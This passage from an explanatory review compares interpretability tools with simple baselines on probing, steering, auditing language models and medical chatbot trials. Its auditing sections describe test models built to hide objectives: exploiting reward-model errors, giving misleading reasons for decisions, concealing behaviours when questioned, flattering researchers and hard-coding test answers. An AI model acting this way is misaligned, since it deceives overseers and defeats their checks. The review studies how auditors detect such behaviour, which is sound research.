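One learned list of weights, *v*, detects the concept, as in an ordinary linear probe, and a second list, *q*, determines how much each token counts. When both methods could choose between the last token and the whole text, the autoencoder's win rate fell to 8.7%.

More than half of the apparent gain came from using a baseline that had no access to most of the text. These percentages come from small numbers, though. The paper reports 60 datasets in this experiment, but no number of wins out of 60 gives these percentages, which match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46. A net change of five datasets is too small to show precisely how much the better baseline reduced the gain, and an 8.7% win rate still leaves a few datasets where the features may help.

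### Flaws in the datasets

Features might also help people see what a classifier relies on, because their labels are readable. In one of the 113 datasets, the task is to tell whether a person or ChatGPT wrote a text. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated the two fairly well (AUC 0.82) but responded mainly to full stops. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style.

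An ordinary logistic regression probe can expose the same flaw, although at first it seemed that only an autoencoder could have revealed it. At the suggestion of Neel Nanda, the paper's senior author, the researchers ran their probe over 2.8 million tokens of unrelated text and found that its score was highest on punctuation.

The second case involved CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One feature responded to sentences that were labelled grammatical but looked wrong, and many of them were ungrammatical. The ordinary probe also picked out mislabelled sentences. The majority vote of three language models differed from the original label for 25% of the 1,000 sentences checked.

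On these disputed sentences, the single feature agreed with the vote much more often than the ordinary probe did. But this test has the same fault as the one on attacked photographs in the previous section. Every original label in it is wrong, so any classifier that often disagrees with the labels will score well. Over all the sentences, the feature and the probe were about equally accurate. Since the disputed sentences were about a quarter of the total, for every three points by which the feature beat the probe on them, it must have trailed by about one point on the rest. The feature could still be useful to someone looking for label errors, but it would raise more false alarms.

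Kantamneni and Engels accept that the autoencoder made the work easier, because public tools already offer labels and examples for its features. They also point out that looking at where an ordinary probe's score peaks reveals only the strongest thing the probe relies on, and would probably miss a flaw that came second or third.

### Harmful requests at Google DeepMind

In 2025, Smith, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues from Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar result on one task with obvious practical value, detecting harmful requests. The two projects were not fully independent, since Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on both.

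The team trained probes on harmful and harmless requests. Some included jailbreaks, which are pieces of text meant to get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Others were harmless but made to look harmful, for example by asking only how many words a harmful sentence contained. The test was difficult because its requests came from other collections and used jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from training. The team expected a probe with thousands of weights to learn quirks of the training jailbreaks, and a probe with a few meaningful features to work better on new ones.

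They found the opposite. The linear probe was almost perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. The best single feature could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 features fitted the training data and did well on similar requests, but was clearly worse on the new jailbreaks. Retraining the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The features did help the team clean the data. One of the features that best separated the two classes responded to question marks, and only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before comparing the probes, so the autoencoder also helped the linear probe. Without that help, the linear probe might have learned to rely on question marks and generalised less well. The team thinks it could have found these flaws by other means, though it isn't sure it would have.

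Smith and colleagues then gave research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority. They say the probing result alone would not have been enough, and they also cite other groups' failures on related tasks and known defects in the features. They still recommend autoencoders for exploring puzzling behaviour. But they argue that a major advance in interpretability should have produced clear wins more easily, and they suspect that the field has invested too much in autoencoders.

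### Steering a model towards a concept

Features can also change what a model writes. If a feature represents the Golden Gate Bridge, strengthening it while the model answers should make it mention the bridge. This is called steering, and the simplest alternative is to ask the model to mention the bridge.

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering and detection on 500 concepts at each of two layers in two Gemma models. The concepts came from the published labels of the autoencoder's own features. For steering, a language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and reading fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. The table shows averages over the models and layers.

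| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning (LoReFT) | – | 0.741 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, the paper's new method | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
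| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

Prompting and fine-tuning clearly beat the autoencoder at steering. Two methods that learn one direction per concept from labelled examples did too, though the simpler one, which uses the difference between class averages, was far behind prompting.

Poor labels seem to have caused much of the autoencoder's trouble with detection. Choosing a feature by how well it separated the training examples, instead of by its label, raised the AUC from 0.695 to 0.917. Wu and colleagues also attribute the weak results partly to the labels. But better selection did not improve steering, and 0.917 is hardly better than the score from counting words, which needs no access to the model's activations. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but was worse than the autoencoder at steering, so it is a strong baseline only for detection.

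*AxBench* has since become a standard example of the comparisons that interpretability research should make. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) argue that the field has had little practical effect partly because it has made too few rigorous comparisons. Under their checklist, new methods should outperform prompting and fine-tuning.

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offer what they call a partial rebuttal. They relabelled features by matching them with the tags users had given their posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept up to 50 of the best matches per site, favouring features likely to affect the model's output, and tuned the steering strength for each one. On several sites, steering then scored about as well as the LoRA fine-tuning in *AxBench*, but prompting was still better.

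The new autoencoder scores match those of fine-tuning, but the two methods were tested on different concepts. The LoRA scores come from the original *AxBench* concepts, while the autoencoder scores come from tags such as "baseball". Prompting also scored higher on the tags, which suggests that they are easier, so fine-tuning might have scored higher on them too. The selection also limited the test to concepts for which the autoencoder had good features, and someone who needs to steer a model towards a particular concept may find no such feature. Still, the experiment shows that well-labelled features can control a model far better than the first results suggested.

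### Whether a perfect autoencoder would win

Critics argue that the probing experiments are weak evidence about sparse autoencoders. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher who has used autoencoder features to remove bias from a classifier, made this argument in an exchange with Nanda. Even if an autoencoder broke activations into human concepts with nothing missing, he wrote, a probe on a few of those concepts might generalise no better than an ordinary probe. In this view, the experiments tested the idea that classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which could be false however good the autoencoder is.

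A commenter on the *Takeaways* post gave two reasons why a perfect autoencoder could do worse than an ordinary probe. The model may have no feature for the concept; for instance, Gemma may never represent whether one sentence logically follows from another unless someone asks it to. Or the concept may be a mixture of hundreds of features, too many for a probe limited to 16 or 128. In either case, an ordinary probe can still combine many weak clues.

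The concept in the labels may also differ from the one the model represents. In a comment on the DeepMind post, one reader imagined a model that represents "schmarmful" intent, which nearly always coincides with the harmful intent in the labels. A faithful autoencoder would find schmarmful intent and score worse whenever the two differed. The reader suggested that a fairer test would be to predict something the model itself does, such as whether it will refuse.

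Nanda replied that people had hoped for more than this defence allows. The early ambition was to break the model's activations down completely and crisply into concepts, and he thought such a breakdown should have done better. He also argued that if usefulness is the justification for autoencoders, they should help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful requests. He would have been satisfied with a narrow loss. A large gap suggested to him that the autoencoder had failed to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the autoencoder was poor.

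One DeepMind result helps to separate these possibilities. The team also trained linear probes on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, with no limit on the number of features. These probes generalised worse than probes on the original activations, so the autoencoder had discarded relevant information that a perfect one would have kept. Part of the loss in performance is therefore due to a defect in current autoencoders, though the experiment doesn't show how much of the rest a perfect one would recover.

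Another criticism concerns the choice of layer. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their main tests on layer 20 because the baselines did best there. A concept might be captured by a single feature at layer 12 but spread across many by layer 20, which would hurt a probe limited to a few features more than one that can use everything. The commenter proposed adding every method at several layers to the quiver. Nanda conceded that the fixed layer somewhat favours ordinary probes, but said he would be surprised if it made a big difference. Using validation data to select the layer for both sparse autoencoder probes and ordinary ones would settle the question.

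### What a strong baseline says about the task

Marks sees two possible lessons when a simple baseline matches an autoencoder. One is that the task was easier than it looked, so the autoencoder's success was weaker evidence for autoencoders. The other is that tasks where interpretability beats simpler methods are rarer than people thought, which counts against the whole field. How much weight each lesson deserves depends on the baseline. When linear probes found the same dataset flaws as the autoencoder, Marks thought the credit mostly moved from one interpretability method to another, because someone had inspected the probe to see what it responded to. In his view, a probe used only as a classifier is not an interpretability method, so if it outperforms an autoencoder, interpretability was less needed.

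One example comes from Marks's own work on a task called Bias in Bios, in which a classifier must learn people's professions from short biographies without relying on gender. Marks and colleagues had a person inspect the features the classifier used and switch off those related to gender. This needed no labelled examples that separate gender from profession. Another researcher later found that deleting gendered words from the biographies also worked well. Marks accepts that the task is therefore easier than he had believed, and he is less confident that the method will work on harder ones. He still thinks few other techniques could remove an unwanted influence without such labelled examples. Another participant in the discussion doubted that this problem would arise often, since the effort spent on interpretability could go into collecting the missing examples instead.

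### Tasks on which autoencoders do better

Autoencoder probes have beaten ordinary ones in some reports. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) found that they did so when little computing power was available at the time of use. Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, reports in *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* that they were much better than other probes at detecting personal information in real data after training on synthetic data. In DeepMind's tests, autoencoder probes did worse than ordinary ones under this kind of shift between training and test data. The results may differ because names and phone numbers are easier to capture in a few features than harmful intent is, but Goodfire also has a commercial interest in its result.

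*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points to the way autoencoders learn, but first notes that linear probes also have limits. Suppose a model can represent a million concepts and 100 of them are active at once. By the paper's estimate, a suitable nonlinear method could recover the active concepts from about 920 activation numbers. A linear method would need about 20,000, and many models have only around 4,000.

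A standard autoencoder computes its features in one quick pass. Barin-Pacela and colleagues instead solved a separate optimisation problem for each input to find the few dictionary directions that best rebuild its activation. On Pythia-70M, a very small language model, their method was the only one trained without labels that beat probes on the raw activations. On Gemma-2-2B, it beat a common type of autoencoder on all eight datasets. In other experiments, they traced most of the autoencoder's failure to a badly learned dictionary. The work supports the idea behind sparse autoencoders, although the method that succeeded was not itself a sparse autoencoder.

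Sparse autoencoders have a better record when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* that this explains the conflicting results. Probing and steering start from a concept someone has already named, and many methods do these tasks well, but far fewer can list concepts that nobody thought to name.

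Their main example comes from earlier work by Movva and others on what makes people click on news headlines. The researchers trained an autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, picked the features that best predicted clicks and had a language model describe them. The resulting hypotheses were more often statistically significant than those from prompting a language model, topic models or counts of short phrases, and human raters found them more helpful. Prompting is a serious baseline because most people would try it first.

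Unreliable features also matter less when researchers use them to generate hypotheses. A feature that misses half of the headlines about protests is a bad protest detector, but it can still lead a researcher to suspect that protests affect clicks. The researcher can then test this by labeling the headlines directly.

Nanda agrees that the probing results matter little to someone who wants autoencoders only for discovery. He thinks most of their best applications are in discovery, but he had hoped for a more broadly useful tool, and he wants to see practical tasks that discovery makes possible. One participant in the exchange with Marks compared autoencoders to clustering, which gives a quick first look at unfamiliar data but often puts the boundaries between groups in odd places. The same person was unsure whether autoencoders generate better hypotheses about a model's behaviour than black-box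 methods, which need no access to the model's internals and no compute-intensive training beforehand.

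## Tools for auditing language models compared with questioning the model

An auditor of a language model tries to find out what the model does, or what its goals are, without knowing in advance what might be wrong. For example, a model that answers customers' questions well may also flatter them, or favour one country whenever politics comes up. Auditing is therefore a practical test for methods that find concepts nobody has named in advance. The obvious black-box alternative to these methods is to ask the model questions and read its answers.

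### What a white-box tool has to beat

An auditor who can read a model's activations can almost always question the model too. A white-box tool is therefore worth having only if it improves on the best result from questioning alone, under the same limit on questions, computing power or time. An auditor with a tool and fifty answers from the model will probably do better than one with five answers and no tool, but the extra answers may explain the difference.

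Other simple baselines matter too, as a case in Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) shows. Researchers gave a Claude model the hidden objective of exploiting errors in reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. One of the 52 invented errors was scoring any recipe higher if it included chocolate. Of the four teams that investigated the model without knowing its objective, only the three with access to its training data succeeded. On the best team, one researcher found the crucial training documents in 90 minutes by giving the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and browsing the sparse autoencoder features that the sentence activated.

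Semantic search, which ranks documents by similarity of meaning, found the documents equally well from the same sentence without using the model. Finding them therefore did not show that the autoencoder could extract knowledge that the model did not reveal. The autoencoder did better than search at explaining why the model had put chocolate in an omelette. Searching with the recipe returned only other recipes, not the documents, but some of the features active while the model wrote the recipe concerned reward-model errors. Switching these features on and off showed that they caused the model to add chocolate.

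A similar control weakened the evidence for tools that put activations into words. In these tools, a second language model receives the first model's activations and answers questions about them. In one common test, the first model reads the name of a country and the tool has to give the country's currency. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, gave a language model the input text and the question, but no activations. Over six such tasks, Llama 3 averaged 0.64 with the text alone, the same as the better of two tools. Ministral averaged 0.68, compared with 0.61 for the better tool. The tools may well have read something in the activations, but these tasks can't show that they did, because a model can do at least as well from the text alone.

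### Models with known rules

If questioning alone could reveal the answer, an apparent gain from a white-box tool may just reflect better questioning. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "elicitation confounder" in *Pando*. To separate the tool's contribution from that of questioning, they built 720 test models and controlled how much questioning would reveal about each one.

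Each model is a version of Gemma-2-2B that uses a hidden rule to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The input gives ten facts, including the car's brand, year and price, and the rule is a decision tree that checks one to four of them. A third of the models learned to give the true reason after each decision. Another third learned to give a false reason that cites only facts the rule ignores. The rest learned to answer yes or no without giving a reason.

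Every method received the same ten random inputs with the test model's answers. A language model (GPT-5.1) used these examples and, in most conditions, the output of one tool to write a rule. Another language model then applied the rule to 90 new inputs, and the score was the share of the test model's decisions that it predicted correctly. To get the test model's own reason, the researchers started its reply with its answer and the word "because", then let it continue.

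### A limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on a tool's contribution. Let *D* be the ten examples, *V* the model's stated reason, *W* the tool's output, *X* a new input and *Y* the model's decision on it. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, then

0 ≤ Acc*(*D*, *V*, *W*) − Acc*(*D*, *V*) ≤ √(½ *I*(*Y*; *W* | *D*, *V*, *X*))

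The conditional mutual information *I* is the average amount by which the tool's output reduces uncertainty about the decision for someone who already has the examples, the stated reason and the new input. The extra accuracy can't exceed the square root of half that amount.

The gain can't be negative because a predictor can ignore the tool. The upper limit holds because the tool can improve the best guess only by changing the probability of a yes, and Pinsker's inequality limits the size of that change based on the information gained.

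If a truthful reason settles the decision, no uncertainty remains and the limit is zero, however well the tool reads the activations. In other cases the limit is loose. Even 0.007 nats of information, a hundredth of the uncertainty in a coin toss, would allow a gain of almost 6 percentage points. The limit also applies only to ideal predictors. A real investigator may get nothing from an informative tool, or may benefit from one that adds no information because it points out something they had missed in the examples.

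### What helped to predict the models' decisions

The table shows how often the predictions matched the models' decisions. All methods had the ten examples.

| Added to the ten examples | Models that give no reason | Truthful reason | Misleading reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's stated reason | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Plain gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
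| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |
| Search over decision trees | 77.1% | 76.3% | 78.5% |

Asking the model for its reason raised accuracy by 8.8 points when the reason was truthful. That was a larger gain than any white-box tool gave, although the lead over RelP is within the margin of error. Misleading reasons made predictions slightly worse than they were with the examples alone. The drop may be small because the ten correct answers helped show that some of the reasons were false.

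Among the white-box tools, only the two gradient methods consistently beat the examples alone. Both measure how strongly each fact in the input affects the choice between yes and no. RelP, one of the two, changes the calculation to make it more accurate. With three examples instead of ten, RelP's lead over the examples alone grew to about 10 points for models that gave no reason or a misleading one.

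The other tools' outputs mostly reflected what was in the input. Zhong and colleagues used each tool's output to score the importance of each fact, then analysed why the scores varied. For RelP, whether the hidden rule used the fact accounted for 56% of the variation. For the logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into likely next words, it accounted for 2%, while which fact was being scored accounted for 47%. Such a tool may show that the model has encoded the car's brand whether or not the brand affects the decision.

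The method in the last row of the table is a stronger black-box baseline than the examples alone. It uses no language model, but generates many possible decision trees, keeps those that fit the ten examples and takes a vote among them. It came within 0.2 points of RelP on models with misleading reasons and beat the plain gradient on two of the three groups. A better analysis of the same answers could therefore provide much of the gain from white-box access. However, the search had an unfair advantage because it was designed around the fact that the rule was a decision tree, which an auditor of a real model would not know.

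### Weaknesses of the test

The researchers gave each agent either the stated reason or a tool's output, so the table compares the two as alternatives. It doesn't measure the quantity in the formula, which is how much a tool would add for an auditor who had already asked the model for its reason. The researchers also cut the reason off after ten tokens. A reason with three or four conditions is longer than that, so the questioning baseline was probably weaker than it could have been.

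Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, found further problems with the car-buying models that give no reason. (A "model organism" is a model that researchers train to show a known behaviour so that they can test tools on it.) Training had reduced the models' general chat score to 85.7% of the original Gemma's, and one model gave no reason when asked for one. A model in this state is a poor test of questioning. But when Wang and colleagues retrained 80 models more gently, improvement in a model's chat score did not predict improvement in the usefulness of its stated reason.

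Some rules were also simpler than intended. A tree that checks the brand and then the price doesn't depend on the price if both price branches give the same answer. Half of the 20 two-fact rules that Wang and colleagues examined depended on only one fact. They also found that the language model that writes down the rule adds a lot of noise. In five runs with RelP on the same three-fact model, accuracy ranged from 47% to 87%. Pando's averages cover 240 models per column, which smooths out much of this noise, but a result for a single model is unreliable.

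Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that their models are small, their rules are artificial, and their auditor can't choose its own questions. They argue that tools that fail in such a simple setting are unlikely to work in harder ones. This argument is reasonable for the gradient methods, but less so for sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders were trained on the original Gemma, before the hidden rules existed, so they may have had no feature for a newly learned decision. A larger model might also represent its learned behavior more clearly.

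### An AI investigator with different tools

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) sets a more open task. Its 56 models, based on Llama 3.3 70B, each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback. The models rarely admit these behaviours when asked. An AI investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions the model and then submits ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The investigator succeeds if a language model judges any of the guesses correct. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

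| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, in batches | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, in batches | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, in batches | 51.6% |
| The same three tools, one prompt at a time | 34.5–35.0% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three most successful tools are all black-box. In text completion, the model continues plain text instead of answering a user. In the second method, the model writes what the user might say next. In prefilling, the investigator writes the opening words of the model's answer. The batch versions use another language model to write 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and return all the results. The white-box tools included autoencoders, the logit lens and activation oracles, which describe activations in words. The white-box tools helped somewhat on the easiest group of models, with an average success rate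 of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On the hardest group, no tool of either kind added more than 2.1 percentage points.

Comparing a tool only with ordinary chat can therefore make the tool look better than it is. For one model that opposes AI regulation, the investigator succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and 8 with autoencoder features, but 15 each with batch prefilling and batch text completion. This model was one of 12 that the researchers had used while developing their tools, so the autoencoder's result may be better than it would be on a new model.

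The budgets were not fully matched either. The researchers limited how much the investigator could write, but not how many answers it could get from the model. One batch call could return 100 answers, while the autoencoder, logit lens and activation oracle tools used a fixed set of 50 prompts. The results show which of these tools an auditor should choose, but not that the model's outputs are more informative than its activations.

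The success rates also need a baseline, because ten guesses could include the right answer by luck. Flattery, invented citations and deference to users are well-known faults of language models, and all three are among the 14 behaviours. A fixed list of guesses that matched five of the 14 would succeed 36% of the time without questioning the models at all. This doesn't affect the ranking of the tools, since all of them had ten guesses, but it makes the 35.5% success rate weaker evidence of what ordinary questioning reveals.

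### Good evidence that the investigator can't use

Sheshadri and colleagues tested each tool's output separately before the full audits. Some tools produced good evidence of the hidden behaviour in these tests but did not help the investigator find it in the full audits. The researchers call this the "tool-to-agent gap".

In two thirds of the runs that offered text completion one prompt at a time, the investigator never tried it. With prefilling, it often chose opening words that the model would probably have produced anyway. The batch versions did this work for the investigator, which helps to explain why they did so much better.

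Other tools distracted the investigator from better lines of questioning. Honesty steering changes a model's activations to make it more candid, but the steered models often reported faults they did not have, and the investigator followed these false leads. In some runs, the investigator also had summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program. After reading them, it questioned the model only about a third as often as it did without them.

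The investigator did not always form the right idea, even when it had relevant evidence. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that gives the expected answers to the test cases. The autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles and code. One of the separate tests did not reveal this difficulty, because its judge already knew the behaviour and only had to decide whether the output pointed to it. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that testing tools in isolation may therefore be misleading.

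People have similar trouble with explanations. Many participants in the experiment with wavy lines predicted the AI's answers poorly even with perfectly placed heatmaps, and few of the people who judged reviews and exam questions reported checking the AI's reasoning. Testing whether the information is correct therefore can't replace testing it with the intended user. It may be easier to help an AI investigator use the information well, because developers can change its instructions or use a more capable model. Claude Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's smaller models, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that better investigators may need less help with their tools.

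### Newer tools on the same models

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. With it, the AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool and 44% for the best white-box tool. But the current version of *AuditBench* reports 58.0% for batch text completion, which would reduce the lead from six points to one if the two sets of runs are comparable. Training the add-on also required about 600 specially made models, which is a lot for a single audit, but auditors can then reuse it to question many models derived from the same original.

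The clearest success for a white-box tool comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One language model describes an activation in words, another reconstructs the activation from that description alone, and training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. AI investigators with this tool did better than the baselines at finding why the model that likes chocolate recipes misbehaved. They could succeed without that model's training data, whereas the one human team without the data had failed.

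The descriptions can include false details, such as the name of a king who does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise reading them for recurring themes and checking the conclusions with other methods. The result is promising, but the test used only one misbehaving model.

### How the choice of test model can favour a tool

A result from one kind of test model may not hold for others, even if the models behave the same way. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They used seven training recipes and adjusted them so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Then they tried to identify the quirks with four white-box tools.

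The scores varied widely between recipes, and the recipe that made one quirk easy to find often did not do the same for another. With activation oracles, the average success rate was 41.1%, but it was only 10.8% for models whose quirk came from examples mixed into the original training data. Szablewski and colleagues consider this method more realistic than adding the quirk in a separate step afterwards. The rate was 16.3% for another 96 models, which had learned a quirk by imitating a test model's answers. If a developer tested a tool on only one of these groups, their opinion of it could depend heavily on which group they used.

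Chance differences in training don't seem to be the reason. When Szablewski and colleagues retrained the cake models with the data in a different order, the scores changed little, although the tools did poorly on most of these models anyway. The tools did best when they could compare a model with a version from before it had the quirk, which auditors of real models often can't do. All the models had about a billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to larger ones.

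The black-box results in *AuditBench* also depend on how the models were trained. Half of the models learned their behaviour from documents that describe it, and half from example conversations. Batch text completion succeeded about 85% of the time on the document-trained models but about 31% on the conversation-trained ones. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour may write another such document when given plain text to continue. If the benchmark had included only conversation-trained models, text completion would have looked like a minor improvement on ordinary chat.

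Researchers can also favour white-box tools by excluding models on which questioning works. Szablewski and colleagues excluded one group of models from their main results because a language model could often guess the quirk from ordinary answers. This was sensible for comparing training recipes, but a benchmark that kept only models on which questioning fails could not fairly compare white-box tools with questioning. *AuditBench* also tends to favour white-box tools, because its models rarely disclose their behaviour when asked, but black-box tools still did best there.

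Wang and colleagues recommend giving auditors white-box tools in addition to the model's answers, and they tested this on 163 models that had learned a medical bias about patients' race, sex or age. All three tools helped the investigator identify racial biases, but honesty steering lowered the investigator's average score for age biases by 0.21 on a five-point scale.

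## Doctors and patients using a language model, compared with the model alone

When a classifier judges a photograph or a review, the AI alone and the human-AI team start from the same input. With a chatbot, the user writes the input, so researchers who want to score the chatbot alone have to write that input themselves, and the score depends on how they do it. Several randomised trials in medicine can help show how much this matters, because they tested people with a language model and also scored the model alone.

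### Fifty doctors with and without GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with 50 American doctors recruited in late 2023, about half of them still in training. Twenty-five, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 through ChatGPT Plus. All 50 could use their normal references, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, so the doctors without GPT-4 were a reasonably strong baseline. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six written cases.

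Each case gave a real patient's history, examination and laboratory results. The doctor listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis, and up to three next steps. Graders marked each answer out of 19 without knowing which group it came from. The findings for and against were worth 12 points and the final diagnosis only 2, so a score of 92% does not mean that 92% of the diagnoses were right.

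The median score was 74% for doctors without GPT-4, 76% for doctors with it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. After adjustment, doctors with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than doctors without it (95% interval −4 to 8). GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors without it (95% interval 2 to 30).

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) points out that the interval around the 2-point result rules out a large benefit from GPT-4 but not a modest one. GPT-4 did help in another trial, in which 92 doctors answered questions about managing patients rather than diagnosing them. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* (2026), scores rose by 6.5 points with GPT-4, though doctors took about two minutes longer per case.

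### The prompt and the prepared cases

The researchers tested GPT-4 alone in a secondary analysis, not as one of the randomised groups. They wrote a prompt using published advice on prompting and improved it over several attempts. They then gave GPT-4 this prompt with the full text and questions for each of the six test cases, running each case three times to produce 18 answers for the graders. They do not report which cases they used while improving the prompt. If they used the test cases, GPT-4's score is probably somewhat inflated.

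The doctors received neither the prompt nor any training, and nine of the 25 with access to GPT-4 had used a language model at most once before. The 16-point gap is therefore between doctors who typed whatever seemed useful to them (76%) and GPT-4 with a carefully developed prompt (92%). The gap might be smaller if the doctors had the researchers' prompt.

The written cases also left out much of a doctor's usual work, because clinicians had already questioned and examined the patient, chosen the tests and summarised the results. A doctor with a real patient has to decide what to ask and notice which answers matter. Goh and colleagues removed some giveaways, for example by replacing the term "livedo reticularis" with a description of a purple, red, lacy rash. But they warn against concluding that a model should diagnose patients without a doctor, because the cases did not test interviewing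 or collecting information.

A later experiment by Brodeur and colleagues used less tidy inputs. According to DHInsights, a health-technology news site, it gave a newer model the records of emergency patients at a Boston hospital as they stood at three points in each patient's stay. The model did well at the first point, when staff had only just assessed how urgent the case was. Strong scores therefore don't require cases edited for a test, though hospital staff had still talked to the patients and written down what they learned.

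Two of the trial's conclusions hold despite these objections. Giving doctors access to GPT-4 did not by itself raise their scores by much, and GPT-4 could answer these cases much better than the doctors did with its help. The trial does not show that GPT-4 would be better than doctors at diagnosing patients, because GPT-4 never dealt with a patient. It also doesn't show that the doctors rejected good advice, since a doctor who asked GPT-4 one narrow question may never have seen the answer that scored 92%. The researchers saved the conversations, but the article doesn't report how often GPT-4 suggested the right diagnosis in them.

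### Members of the public with a chatbot

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, did check the conversations. In 2024 they recruited 1,298 people in Britain and asked each to imagine facing up to two of ten medical scenarios at home. Participants chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that influenced their choice.

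Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models or to a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each group supplied 600 answers.

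To test the models alone, the researchers gave them the full scenario and the same questions, and collected 600 answers from each.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant condition named by the model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Relevant condition mentioned by the model to the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Relevant condition in the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
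| Right course of action, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Right course of action, user's final answer | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

The control group, who had a search engine, chose a course of action about as well as the chatbot users. They were better at naming a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. Augmentation was therefore negative on that task, although the models alone were right about 95% of the time.

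### Where the information was lost

The middle figures in the table allow the gap to be split in two. Let *M* be the share of conversations in which the model mentions a right answer to the user. With *A* for the AI alone and *T* for the team, as before,

*A* − *T* = (*A* − *M*) + (*M* − *T*)

On average, the model alone named a right condition in 95% of cases (*A*). When people used the model, it gave them a right answer in 69% of cases (*M*), and they named a right condition themselves in less than 34.5% (*T*). Accuracy therefore fell by about 26 percentage points from *A* to *M*, and by at least another 34 from *M* to *T*.

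The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out why. In 16 of them, the user's opening message left out necessary information, and users added symptoms later in only 7 of those. One person with the gallstones scenario did not mention where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one added that the headache had started suddenly, a classic warning sign of bleeding around the brain. GPT-4o's reply to the user who mentioned the sudden onset recommended emergency care, while its reply to the other recommended lying down in a dark room. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency in the model. But a doctor would have asked how the headache began, so the lack of follow-up questions may matter more than the model's sensitivity to wording.

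The later loss occurred because users received right answers mixed with wrong ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were right. Users named an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were right. That is only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. Similarly, the AI investigator in *AuditBench* often failed to use good evidence it already had.

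The 60-point gap probably overstates the difference between the models and their users. An answer counted as right if it included any condition on the doctors' list, and there was no penalty for including wrong ones. If the models alone listed more conditions than people did, as chatbots often do, they had more chances to match. The course of action allowed only one choice, and the average gap on that measure was about 12 points, though it was not statistically significant for Llama 3.

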